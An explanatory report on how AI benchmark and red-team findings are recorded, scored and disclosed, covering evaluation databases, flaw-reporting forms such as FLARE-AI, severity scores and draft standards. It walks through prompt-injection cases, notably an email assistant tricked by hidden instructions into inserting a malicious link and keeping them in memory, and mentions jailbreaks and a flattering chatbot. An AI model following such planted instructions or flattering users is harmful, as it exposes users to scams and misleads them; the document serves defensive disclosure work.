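A record with dozens of fields is useful to an engineer but not much help to an official with little time. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, present a website that displays such records differently for different readers. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who build, run or use evaluations. EvalEval's *What Evaluation Cards is built on* explains that the site combines the records in Every Eval Ever with benchmark descriptions and model information, and runs no tests of its own.

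The name is easily confused with EvalCards, a separate proposal from November 2025 by Dhar and colleagues. EvalCards sets out what to report but has no database of results.

Visitors to the Evaluation Cards site first see a summary for non-specialists and can switch to a research view. If a record lacks the model's settings, the research view lists the missing fields, while the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Both views also show who reported a score and warn when scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, but the site gives no grades. The warning can be a false alarm on short tests because it does not account for random variation. On a test with 100 questions, two runs of the same model could easily differ by five points.

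The site also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, if someone writes that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, the site shows that the figure is the accuracy on a smaller set, MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Ghosh and colleagues used the site to study about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They reached three main findings:

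- **Settings:** 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For agents, the plan and limits of the test were missing every time.
- **Description of the benchmark:** for the median benchmark, the records filled only 10.7% of the fields that describe what it measures and how.
- **Independent results:** only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

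Developers documented their settings less well than outsiders did. For the 180 pairs that both reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them.

These figures describe what reached the database, which may be less than people published. A temperature setting in a paper's appendix counts as missing if no program or contributor copied it into the record. The 10.7% figure needs particular care because the site had a detailed description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark therefore probably had none, even if its creators had written a long paper about it. The findings are strong evidence that readers can't get this information in a usable form, but weaker evidence that evaluators never disclosed it.

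When several parties reported results for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of cases. Where different organisations had reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. This is a small sample, but it suggests that a second score will quite often differ from the first.

### A red-team exercise in Every Eval Ever

In this invented example, the company asks a testing firm to attack its meal-planning chatbot. The firm sets 100 attack goals. Each is to get the chatbot to give a recipe containing a particular allergen to a user who has named that allergy. The testers get up to 50 tries at each goal and stop at the first success. A language model judges whether each try succeeded.

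The judge counts 31 goals as reached, four of them on the first try. The testers made 372 tries at these 31 goals and 50 at each of the other 69, which comes to 3,822. The firm could fill in the schema like this:

| Block | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `source_type` | `evaluation_run`, because the firm ran the test itself |
| Source | `evaluator_relationship` | `third_party` |
| Test software | `eval_library` | Name and version of the program that sent the messages |
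| Model and access | `model_info` | The model behind the chatbot, its version and the service that ran it |
| Settings | `generation_config` | Temperature 0.7, at most 1,000 tokens per answer, the chatbot's instructions |
| Results | `source_data` | `other`, a private list of 100 goals |
| Results | `metric_config` | Share of goals reached within 50 tries, from 0 to 1, lower is better; the judge and its instructions |
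| Results | `score_details` | 0.31, with a standard error of 0.046 from 100 goals |
| Individual answers | Companion file | 3,822 conversations, each with its score |

The main result fits the format well because a record can hold several metrics. The firm can list the single-attempt rate of 0.04 beside the repeated-attempt rate of 0.31 and describe the counting rule for each.

The individual answers are harder to record, because every row in the companion file must state whether the answer was correct, and it isn't obvious whether a successful attack counts as correct or incorrect. The schema also has an optional code, calculated from the prompt and the expected answer, for matching the same question across models. Red-teamers write different prompts for each system, so the codes would not match even if the goals were the same. The firm could instead use the goal's number as the sample's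 identifier, as long as other testers did the same.

The schema has no natural place for six things a reader needs. The table lists the nearest existing field for each, along with possible new fields.

| Missing item | Nearest existing field | Possible new fields | What needs prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The service used to reach the model | The attacker's access, skill, time and number of tries | Who the attacker is and what they want |
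| Attacker effort | Tokens and time per answer, which measure the model's work | Number of testers, hours worked, money spent | The testers' experience and strategy |
| Stopping rule | Limits on time, messages or tokens | First success, fixed number of tries, or time limit | Why testers gave up on a goal early |
| Judge error | The judge's name and instructions | True-positive and false-positive rates, number of answers labelled by people | How people chose and labelled those answers |
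| Whether attackers adapted | The order of messages within one conversation | Whether testers saw earlier answers, and which try each new one built on | What they learned and changed |
| Fixes and retests | Links from a record to a corrected version of it | The original test's identifier, the date of the fix, the goals repeated | What the company changed |

Some items, such as threat models, need both fields and prose. One of STREAM's sample texts describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. The degree and the budget could be fields. But the text also treats expert laboratory advice from a model as a danger, because it assumes that laboratory technique is a major barrier for such people. Readers need that reasoning to judge whether the test was relevant.

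Some of the missing items are hard to interpret without the others. Suppose people reread the 31 answers that the judge counted as successes and find that four of the recipes are harmless. If the judge missed no real successes, the correct rate is between 27% and 31%, because the testers stopped working on those four goals when the judge reported a success, and their remaining tries might have worked. A reader can work out this range only if the record gives both the judge's errors and the stopping rule.

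Retests can mislead even more. Suppose the company repairs the chatbot, and the firm then repeats the 27 confirmed goals and reaches five of them. A program that compared the new rate of 0.19 with the old rate of 0.31 would report a modest improvement. But the firm chose these 27 goals because it had reached all of them before, so the rate on the same goals fell from 100% to 19%. The change on the full set of 100 goals is unknown, because the repair may have weakened the chatbot against attacks that used to fail. A field linking the two tests, along with a list of the repeated goals, would prevent the false comparison.

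The firm could put all this information into the schema's fields for additional details, which accept almost anything. People could read it, but programs could not compare it reliably unless every firm used the same fields with the same meaning. One firm might write "person_hours: 120" and another "effort: three weeks, two testers".

Under the project's rules, maintainers can approve new fields without a formal proposal if the additions don't break existing records. Batzner and colleagues included a field only if at least one existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected other evaluators to be able to supply it. The number of tries and the stopping rule should meet these criteria easily, since testers need both to run the exercise. Judge error is a harder case because testers must pay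 people to label answers before they can report it.

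## How individual flaws are described, ranked and passed on

Schemas such as Every Eval Ever record a whole test, but engineers repair one flaw at a time. Suppose an independent researcher writes a hidden instruction that gets the email assistant to put a malicious link in its summary 30 times out of 100. The same instruction then works on a rival's assistant, which runs on a different model. Up to four companies may need to know: the two that sell the assistants and the two that built the models. They have to recognise that they share a flaw, decide how urgent it is, and find out whether a repair works.

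### What software security offers

Software security has handled such cases for decades through coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a vulnerability privately, the companies responsible get a limited time to fix it, and the researcher may then publish. If the vulnerability affects several companies, a coordinator can contact them all. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988.

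Three shared references make the reports easier to pass on:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier, so everyone can tell which one a report is about.
- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) sorts vulnerabilities by the underlying mistake. CWE-20, for example, is for software that doesn't check its input properly.
- CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates severity from 0 to 10, using details such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the attack exposes private data.

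Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, cite studies in which reports from outsiders improved security and led companies to release repairs much sooner.

This system suits the ordinary software inside an AI product, such as the old copy of FFmpeg that Microsoft's red team found. It suits the email flaw less well, partly because the assistant's behaviour varies. Longpre and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model has no clear line between an exploited state and a normal one. An engineer who tried the researcher's message three times would have a 34% chance of seeing no failure, and might close the report as a false alarm.

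The engineer may also be testing a different system from the one the researcher attacked. Most people use AI models through an online service, where the developer can change the version without users noticing.

The number of companies involved is another difficulty. CERT/CC has methods for coordinating many companies at once, but a coordinator first has to know which products are vulnerable. This is hard to determine because an attack on one AI model often works on others, and companies often build models into their products without telling the public.

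Finally, an update to ordinary software usually removes a vulnerability, whereas a repair to an AI system may only make the attack succeed less often. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use it. If 1% of tries still got through, and the tries were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries. When an AI flaw is marked as "fixed", recipients therefore also need the attack's success rate before and after the repair, measured in the same way. Majumdar and colleagues add that organisations should check whether the repair has caused new problems.

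### The AI Flaw Report

In March 2025, 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields proposed a flaw disclosure system designed for AI. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises the plan, which includes a standard AI Flaw Report, a central office to forward reports, and legal protection for researchers.

The report identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies it breaks. Tags help the recipient decide what to deal with first. If the flaw is in a model's output, Longpre and Appel recommend adding statistics on how often the bad output appears. If the report said it appeared in 30 of 100 tries, the engineer who saw three harmless summaries would know to keep trying.

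The central office, called a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send each report to everyone who might have to act on it, including developers and data suppliers. The researcher with the malicious email would then write one report instead of four.

Longpre and Appel also want developers to accept reports of more kinds of flaw. Many companies pay outsiders for reports through bug bounties, but often only for security problems. The meal-planning chatbot that recommends satay to someone with a peanut allergy probably wouldn't qualify, because its flaw isn't a security problem.

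### Twelve reporting systems and one new form

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, implements much of this plan. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three let reporters stay anonymous. Nine offered a way to make reports public, and eight had a stated process for coordinating with other organisations. Coordination may be less common in practice, because the researchers found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors.

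They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some were security researchers, who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found. The survey and the consultations revealed five problems.

| Problem | Example from the research | FLARE-AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters can't find the right channel | Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes | A guide to 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
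| Systems accept and classify different flaws | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme accepts only three | One form for every kind of flaw |
| Forms collect different information | The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53 | Six required fields, and up to 30 in all |
| Recipients rarely pass reports on | Researchers filled in several overlapping forms about one flaw | One report that computers can read, for several recipients |
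| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Only one system gave guidance on child sexual abuse material | A check at the start that sends reporters to the proper authorities |

Security researchers, who write the reports, warned that long forms would put people off. But developers, who receive the reports, wanted to know the model, its version, the reporter's location, and whether the reporter had used a website, an API or another company's product. To serve both groups, FLARE-AI shows only the questions that earlier answers make relevant. The experts also prompted smaller changes, such as renaming the "policy violations" field "potential policy violations", because filling in the old field seemed to mean admitting wrongdoing.

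The form has eight steps. In the first, the reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third question ends the normal process. The other two answers determine whether the flaw counts as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The email flaw would be a vulnerability if no scammer had used it yet. The satay recipe would be a hazard if nobody had eaten the dish.

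The reporter then names the system and can leave contact details. Later questions cover the kind of harm, how to reproduce the flaw, the policies it may break and any plans to publish it. In the last step, the reporter downloads the report and chooses recipients from suggestions based on the earlier answers. FLARE-AI doesn't need to keep a copy.

The download is in JSON-LD, which gives each item a label with a defined meaning. If the report names a model, a program can look up its developer and add that company to the list of recipients. FLARE-AI can also convert reports to suit CVE, CWE and CVSS, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), and the formats used by CERT/CC and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

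A sample report in the paper describes an attack that extracted part of the inner workings of OpenAI's models, but it gives the flaw's prevalence only as "uncommon". One reporter might use that word for 1 try in 10 and another for 1 in 10,000. The form has fields for statistics, but they are optional. The sample also lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, while the free-text description names two other models that the attacker extracted data from. A program that read only the system field would miss them. All three models belong to OpenAI, but if they had come from different companies, the report might not have reached everyone who needed it.

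### Who receives the reports

FLARE-AI went online on July 1, 2026. The paper describes sending reports to dozens of organisations, but in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called the website a demo and said that only a few organisations had so far agreed to receive reports directly.

CERT/CC is the most important recipient so far. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures. CERT/CC staff review each report and, if it warrants action, contact the companies concerned. They can also issue CVE identifiers. For the email flaw, a CVE identifier would give all four companies a single name for the problem, and a coordinator could look for other vulnerable products.

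Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI as an early-stage project that depends on AI developers' willingness to take part. They found that only two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed what is now SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

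A developer that accepts reports may still stop researchers from passing them on to others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that researchers who report biological or chemical jailbreaks to OpenAI or Anthropic must sign confidentiality agreements, which do not clearly allow them to warn other developers. Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers report the same method elsewhere. Its terms are much better suited to a flaw that affects several models.

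Companies also launched an industry alliance in July 2026 that plans to analyse its members' incident reports and notify the parties affected (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It had more than 120 members by early August, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not among them.

Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Their user sessions helped improve the form but can't show how developers will treat the reports.

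### One flaw in three classifications

Recipients use categories to send a report to the right team and to find similar flaws. Three widely used sources of categories were made for different purposes. OWASP, a non-profit, publishes lists of common security risks, including a top ten for applications built on language models. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists what an organisation should do about risk, under the headings govern, map, measure and manage.

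The automated red-teaming platform built by Dheekonda and colleagues attaches labels from all three to each finding. Using the same labels, the email flaw might look like this:

| Source | Label | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP top ten for language models | LLM01, Prompt Injection | A type of security risk |
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | The attacker's technique |
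| NIST framework | MS-2.7, measuring AI risk | Something the organisation should do |

Mapping one list to another loses any distinction that appears in only one of them. ATLAS has separate codes for jailbreaks and for direct prompt injection, in which the attacker gives the model instructions without hiding them in other material. In Dheekonda and colleagues' test of Llama Scout, both codes appear alongside OWASP's LLM01, so a recipient who sees only LLM01 can't work out the ATLAS code. The difference affects the repair, because the email assistant needs protection from the messages it reads, whereas a jailbreak comes from the person using the assistant.

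The NIST label leaves out even more detail about the flaw, because it could apply to almost any security test. An auditor could use it to check that the company had done some testing, but it is too general for an engineer to use to find similar flaws.

None of the three labels describes the harm. They would be the same whether the malicious link led to a fake login page or to software that locks the victim's files. FLARE-AI handles this better because it categorizes flaws and harms separately, drawing on OWASP for flaws and on AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents, for harms. But information about the harm can be lost when FLARE-AI converts a report for a vulnerability database, since such databases may record only the technical flaw.

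Even lists from the same organisation need to be mapped to each other. OWASP has a top ten for language-model applications, another for AI agents, and a list of ten core risks in its scoring system for agents. An appendix matches the two agent lists. A report should give the name and version of the list each label comes from, and keep the original description of the flaw in case the mapping is wrong.

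### OWASP's severity score

A company with 200 open findings has to decide which to repair first. The scoring system that OWASP published in March 2026, AIVSS version 0.8, starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to what the AI agent can do. The assessor rates ten features of the agent, such as its freedom to act without approval, its access to tools and its long-term memory. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1. The score then follows from two formulas:

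uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ratings / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that it can be exploited, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the email flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 and the researcher has shown that it can be exploited. One assistant only summarises messages, and its ratings add up to 2. The other can also send messages and remember past conversations, and its ratings add up to 6.

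| | Only summarises | Can also send messages |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Uplift | 0.97 | 2.91 |
| AIVSS with weak protections | 6.0, Medium | 7.9, High |
| AIVSS with partial protections | 5.0, Medium | 6.6, Medium |
| AIVSS with strong protections | 4.0, Medium | 5.3, Medium |

The score reflects a real difference, because a hijacked assistant that can send messages could pass the scam on to everyone in the address book. But the score also depends heavily on the assessor's opinion of the protections. Rating them partial instead of weak would lower the second assistant from High to Medium.

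Some results are hard to defend. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but the mitigation factor can lower the final score well below it. With strong protections, no flaw can score above 6.7, so a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.5 would be rated Medium. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0, meaning no impact, would still score 5.8 in the second assistant if that assistant's protections were weak. An engineer could learn very little about the flaw from that score, because it reflects the agent.

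OWASP warns readers not to average scores or to rank findings by small differences within a band. The scores put flaws in order, but a step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same increase in risk as a step from 9 to 10. The same objection applies to the formula, which adds ten three-point ratings with equal weight, so an agent's ability to rewrite its own code counts as much as poor records of its decisions. OWASP calls the lowest mitigation factor provisional and says it will need adjusting as organisations report real results.

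### Anthropic's jailbreak scale

How severe a jailbreak is judged to be can affect whether a model stays available. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 after Anthropic did not immediately fix a jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic then withdrew the model from public use.

When the model returned in July, Anthropic said that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and published a draft scale for cyberattack jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic explicitly modelled the proposal on CVSS. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

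An assessor adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find the method

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would be. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors may raise the level, for example if a fix is unlikely soon, but they may not lower it.

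Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but one that gets a model to find it today is CJS-0, because every scanner can.

A level can therefore go out of date without any change in the model. It may fall as ordinary tools improve, or rise if someone posts a secret method online. This makes sense for deciding what to do today, but a reader comparing two published levels needs to know the date of each assessment and the baseline tools it used.

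Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the new scale, but point out that developers usually grade reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have a reason to understate problems in their own products. They want developers to publish those rules and to let an independent expert hear appeals. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and has disagreed with them over severity.

### The case against a single number

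A single severity score combines questions that different readers may need to answer separately. During the FLARE-AI consultation, academic researchers gave the example of a chatbot that flatters its users, which may have a slight effect on one person but could be serious across millions. Longpre and colleagues replaced their single severity scale with two, one for harm to individuals and one for harm to society.

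The right response to a flaw also depends on who uses the system. A company that uses the email assistant for newsletters might wait for a repair, while a hospital might switch it off the same day. OWASP is working on decision trees for this purpose, based on a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. The user answers a series of questions and arrives at an action instead of a number. OWASP intends the trees to complement its scores.

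A number is still useful for sorting a long list quickly. The strongest argument is against publishing it without the ratings behind it. A buyer who plans to turn off the assistant's ability to send messages could use those ratings to recalculate the 7.9, but would otherwise have to rate the flaw from scratch.

### Findings that a program labels

Automated tools now fill in many of these fields. For each finding, Dheekonda and colleagues' platform records the prompt, the model's answer, a severity level, a score, category labels and a link to the full conversation. Users can export the results as a PDF report or a data file for further analysis.

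The platform bases severity on the type of attack goal and a score from 0 to 1, which an automatic judge gives for how completely the model did what the attacker wanted. A score of at least 0.9 gets the highest severity allowed for that type of goal, which is Critical for harmful content and High for bias. In the Llama Scout test, a job description in gendered language scored 1.0 but could not be rated above High. Severity does not depend on how many people are at risk or how easily an attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

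The labels can also look more precise than they are. The platform assigns them according to the attack goal and the method. For the whole Llama Scout test, Dheekonda and colleagues list only five labels, including the OWASP, ATLAS and NIST labels already described. The findings ranged from ransomware to a recorded phone message sending voters to the wrong polling places. None of the five labels refers to election-related harm, so a buyer looking for it in the exported file would have to search the goals or the answers.

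The headline success rate in that test was 85%, but the platform classed only 401 of the 674 attacks, or 59.5%, as jailbreaks. It classed another 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. Dheekonda and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the headline rate appears to include some refusals. The platform recorded 573 findings, which is 85% of 674. It rated 421 of them Medium or higher, exactly the number of jailbreaks and partial successes combined. The other 152 were rated Low, and they appear to be refusals that the judge had scored high enough to count as findings. If so, the model had refused in more than a quarter of the attacks counted as successes.

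People can correct the platform's labels, and the totals then update automatically. Dheekonda and colleagues recommend this review because automatic judges make mistakes. The Llama Scout exercise took about three hours, but one person would need about 48 hours to check all 573 findings at five minutes each.

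## International standards and official guidance on testing

Researchers, companies and non-profits devised most of the formats described so far, and testers are free to ignore them. A standard from a recognised body has more influence because laws and contracts can refer to it. These bodies have made more progress on benchmarks than on red teaming. In 2026 NIST and a network of government AI institutes each published detailed advice on running benchmarks, while international committees were still drafting their main documents on red teaming.

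### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks on language models and AI agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, though better reports should also help people who buy them. The draft has three stages:

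1. **Define the objective and choose benchmarks.** Evaluators write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result. They also record whether each benchmark measures that directly or is only a proxy.
2. **Run the evaluation.** They fix the prompts, settings and scoring, track the results and look for bugs. They also decide whether the model may use the internet, where it might find the answers.
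3. **Analyse and report the results.**

For the third stage, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that evaluators should give a margin of error and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. The draft also suggests publishing the result for each question alongside the average, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Results for each item would be just as useful in red-team reports, because readers can't predict the success rate for repeated attempts from an overall average.

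A related report, NIST AI 800-3, came out in February. Its main advice, according to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, is to state whether a score describes only the questions in the benchmark or all similar questions, since the second claim needs a wider margin of error.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, supports most of AI 800-2 but says it concentrates too much on average accuracy. It gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time. If the agent always fails the same tasks, a company can avoid using it for them, but this isn't possible if it fails different tasks on each run. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, usually repeating each task five times. Between early 2024 and late 2025, newly released models became steadily more accurate but only slightly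 more reliable.

The researchers want reports to include the variation between runs and the worst outcomes. They also want NIST to treat transcripts as a precondition for judging an agent's safety. On a customer-service benchmark, transcripts showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores would not have revealed. The researchers call their findings preliminary, but their argument about transcripts doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

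Comments on the draft closed on March 31, 2026, and official guidance was still citing it in July. NIST had said it expected to publish guidelines on other kinds of evaluation. In November it released a second draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. "Uplift" means how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something, such as working with dangerous chemicals.

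### The international network's guide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), announced the network's first guide to best practice in July.

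*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft AI 800-2 and is for outside evaluators, who often have little time or money. It covers the first two stages of the NIST draft but has no section on the third. It excludes the interpretation of results and red-team testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The network says it may cover such areas in future.

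Evaluators who follow the guide keep complete logs of the tested model and of any model used as a judge. They record the model's version, the service that ran it, the test code version, all the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. If they tried to jailbreak the model, they document the methods and the effects. These records include some of the facts that a red-team report needs, although the guide is meant for measuring what the model can do.

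Some of the guide's advice would also suit red teaming. Evaluators often adjust prompts to get the best performance from a model, and the guide warns against doing this on the questions used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and the other 20–30% for the final test. If the company with the meal-planning chatbot split its 500 allergy requests this way, it would have 100 to 150 for the final test. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2–3%, compared with 0.6% for all 500. The guide adds that the number of questions matters more than the percentage, so a company with a very large set can keep back more.

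The guide also advises evaluators to always score answers in the same way, but says they may need different prompts for different models, because a prompt that suits one model may get poor results from another. A red-team standard could similarly keep the attack goals, the number of tries and the judge the same, while letting teams adapt their attacks to each system.

### Two ISO/IEC specifications for red teaming

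The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. SC 42 plans to issue its two documents on red teaming as technical specifications.

ISO publishes a technical specification when a subject is still developing, or when its members can't yet agree on a full international standard. Organisations can use the specification immediately, and it can contain requirements. Only the committee responsible has to approve it, whereas a full standard also goes to a vote of ISO's national members. ISO reviews a technical specification within three years and may then revise it, withdraw it or turn it into a full standard. The German standards body, DIN, lists one ISO/IEC technical specification on AI testing as a "pre-standard".

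ISO and IEC published Part 2 of their 42119 series, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, in November 2025. It gives an overview of AI testing and applies the older ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, which covers software testing processes, documents and techniques. ETRI, a South Korean research institute, describes Part 2 as the general basis for later parts on red teaming and generative AI.

Part 7 is about red teaming. ETRI proposed it and is its editor, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. The scope published by ISO/IEC covers every type of AI system and includes definitions, ways to identify risks and attack routes, methods for planning and carrying out an exercise, and procedures for documenting and reporting findings. The methods will follow the 29119 processes "as appropriate".

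The scope does not list what a report must contain. The 29119 series offers a starting point, but an ordinary software test compares one actual result with one expected result. A report on the email assistant would also have to state how many summaries contained the malicious link, in this case 30 of 100, and how the testers counted them.

Part 7 may not make any of this compulsory. Its scope mentions only "guidance" and "recommendations", while the scope of Part 8 also mentions "requirements". Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, explain the difference for a NIST draft that follows ISO/IEC conventions. Anyone who claims to conform to a document must do everything it says they "shall" do, but what it says they "should" do is only advice. If Part 7 contains only advice, a company could omit the number of tries from its report and still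 say that it followed the specification.

SC 42 registered Part 7 as a new project on April 15, 2025. In late August 2026, DIN still listed it as an approved work item, an early stage of drafting.

Part 8 covers red teaming and benchmarking. Singapore proposed it, and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. SC 42 was due to discuss it in Singapore in April 2026, at a meeting of more than 35 national bodies. In June, ISO/IEC reported that a working group had prepared a draft, but the project was still at the same formal stage as Part 7.

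The proposal for Part 8 treats benchmarks and red teaming as complementary, and aims to help organisations assess systems consistently and reproducibly so that people can compare the results. It applies to systems that take text prompts and produce text, such as chatbots. ISO/IEC limits its red teaming to attacks made through prompts, on the grounds that governments and companies mostly red-team this way. These limits exclude tampering with training data, the image generator that drew every secretary as a woman, and the out-of-date FFmpeg software that Microsoft's team exploited. The email attack is a borderline case, because the scammer never types anything into the assistant.

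The proposal also sets no specific numbers, such as a minimum number of prompts. This makes sense for a document that has to suit both hospitals and online shops, but it makes results harder to compare. If one company tests its chatbot with 50 prompts, another uses 5,000, and neither finds a failure, the second result is much stronger evidence. But both companies could have followed the specification, and a buyer could not tell their results apart unless the reports gave the number of prompts.

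### OWASP's manual and ETSI's security standard

Testers who want instructions now can use OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on October 20. It covers models, applications and AI agents, and divides an exercise into eight phases. For the email assistant, they might look like this:

1. **Planning:** the testers and the company agree which accounts the testers may attack.
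2. **Reconnaissance:** the testers find out which model the assistant uses and what it can read.
3. **Attack surface mapping:** they list every way for outside text to reach the model, including attachments and calendar invitations.
4. **Exploitation:** they send a message with hidden instructions and get the malicious link into a summary.
5. **Persistence:** they delete the message and check whether the assistant still follows the instructions, perhaps because it has stored them in its memory.
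6. **Impact assessment:** they work out what a scammer could gain.
7. **Reporting:** they write up the findings so that others can reproduce them.
8. **Remediation:** the company repairs the assistant.

Reporting leads directly to remediation, so the report's first readers are probably the engineers who fix the problems. OWASP emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes, which would help buyers too, but buyers also need to know which attacks failed and how hard the testers tried.

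EN 304 223, a full European standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets basic security requirements for AI systems. It dates from late 2025 and is not itself a legal obligation. According to *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026), developers must test a system's security before release, and the organisations that operate it are expected to test it again before deployment. The tests should include misuse, manipulation and attempts to extract sensitive information. ETSI also encourages the use of independent testers with relevant skills.

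A major update counts as a new release for security purposes. If the company behind the email assistant replaced its model, it would have to test the assistant again, and might find that an attack that used to fail now worked. Organisations must also publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities, but the policy might exclude jailbreaks, as some leading developers' policies have done.

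Woolslayer sees the standard as strong support for AI red teaming. Woolslayer's employer, HackerOne, sells red teaming and runs disclosure programmes, so it benefits from a broad reading of the duties. The duties Woolslayer describes cover when to test and who should do it, but not the format of the results, so two companies could both meet them and give their customers very different reports.

### How the documents compare

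| Document | Method covered | Status | Reporting content | Machine-readable format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026 | Yes: margin of error, results for each question, transcripts, limits on claims | None described |
| International network's guide | Automated benchmarks | Published July 2026 | Partly: logs, settings and margin of error, but not interpretation | None described |
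| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming of any AI system | Approved work item, August 2026 | Planned, contents not yet public | None described |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Benchmarks and red teaming of text systems | Working draft, June 2026 | Planned, contents not yet public | None described |
| OWASP manual | Red teaming of generative AI | Version 1.0, October 2026 | One of eight phases | None described |
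| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security testing of AI systems | Published late 2025 | Disclosure policy, but no described format for test results | None described |

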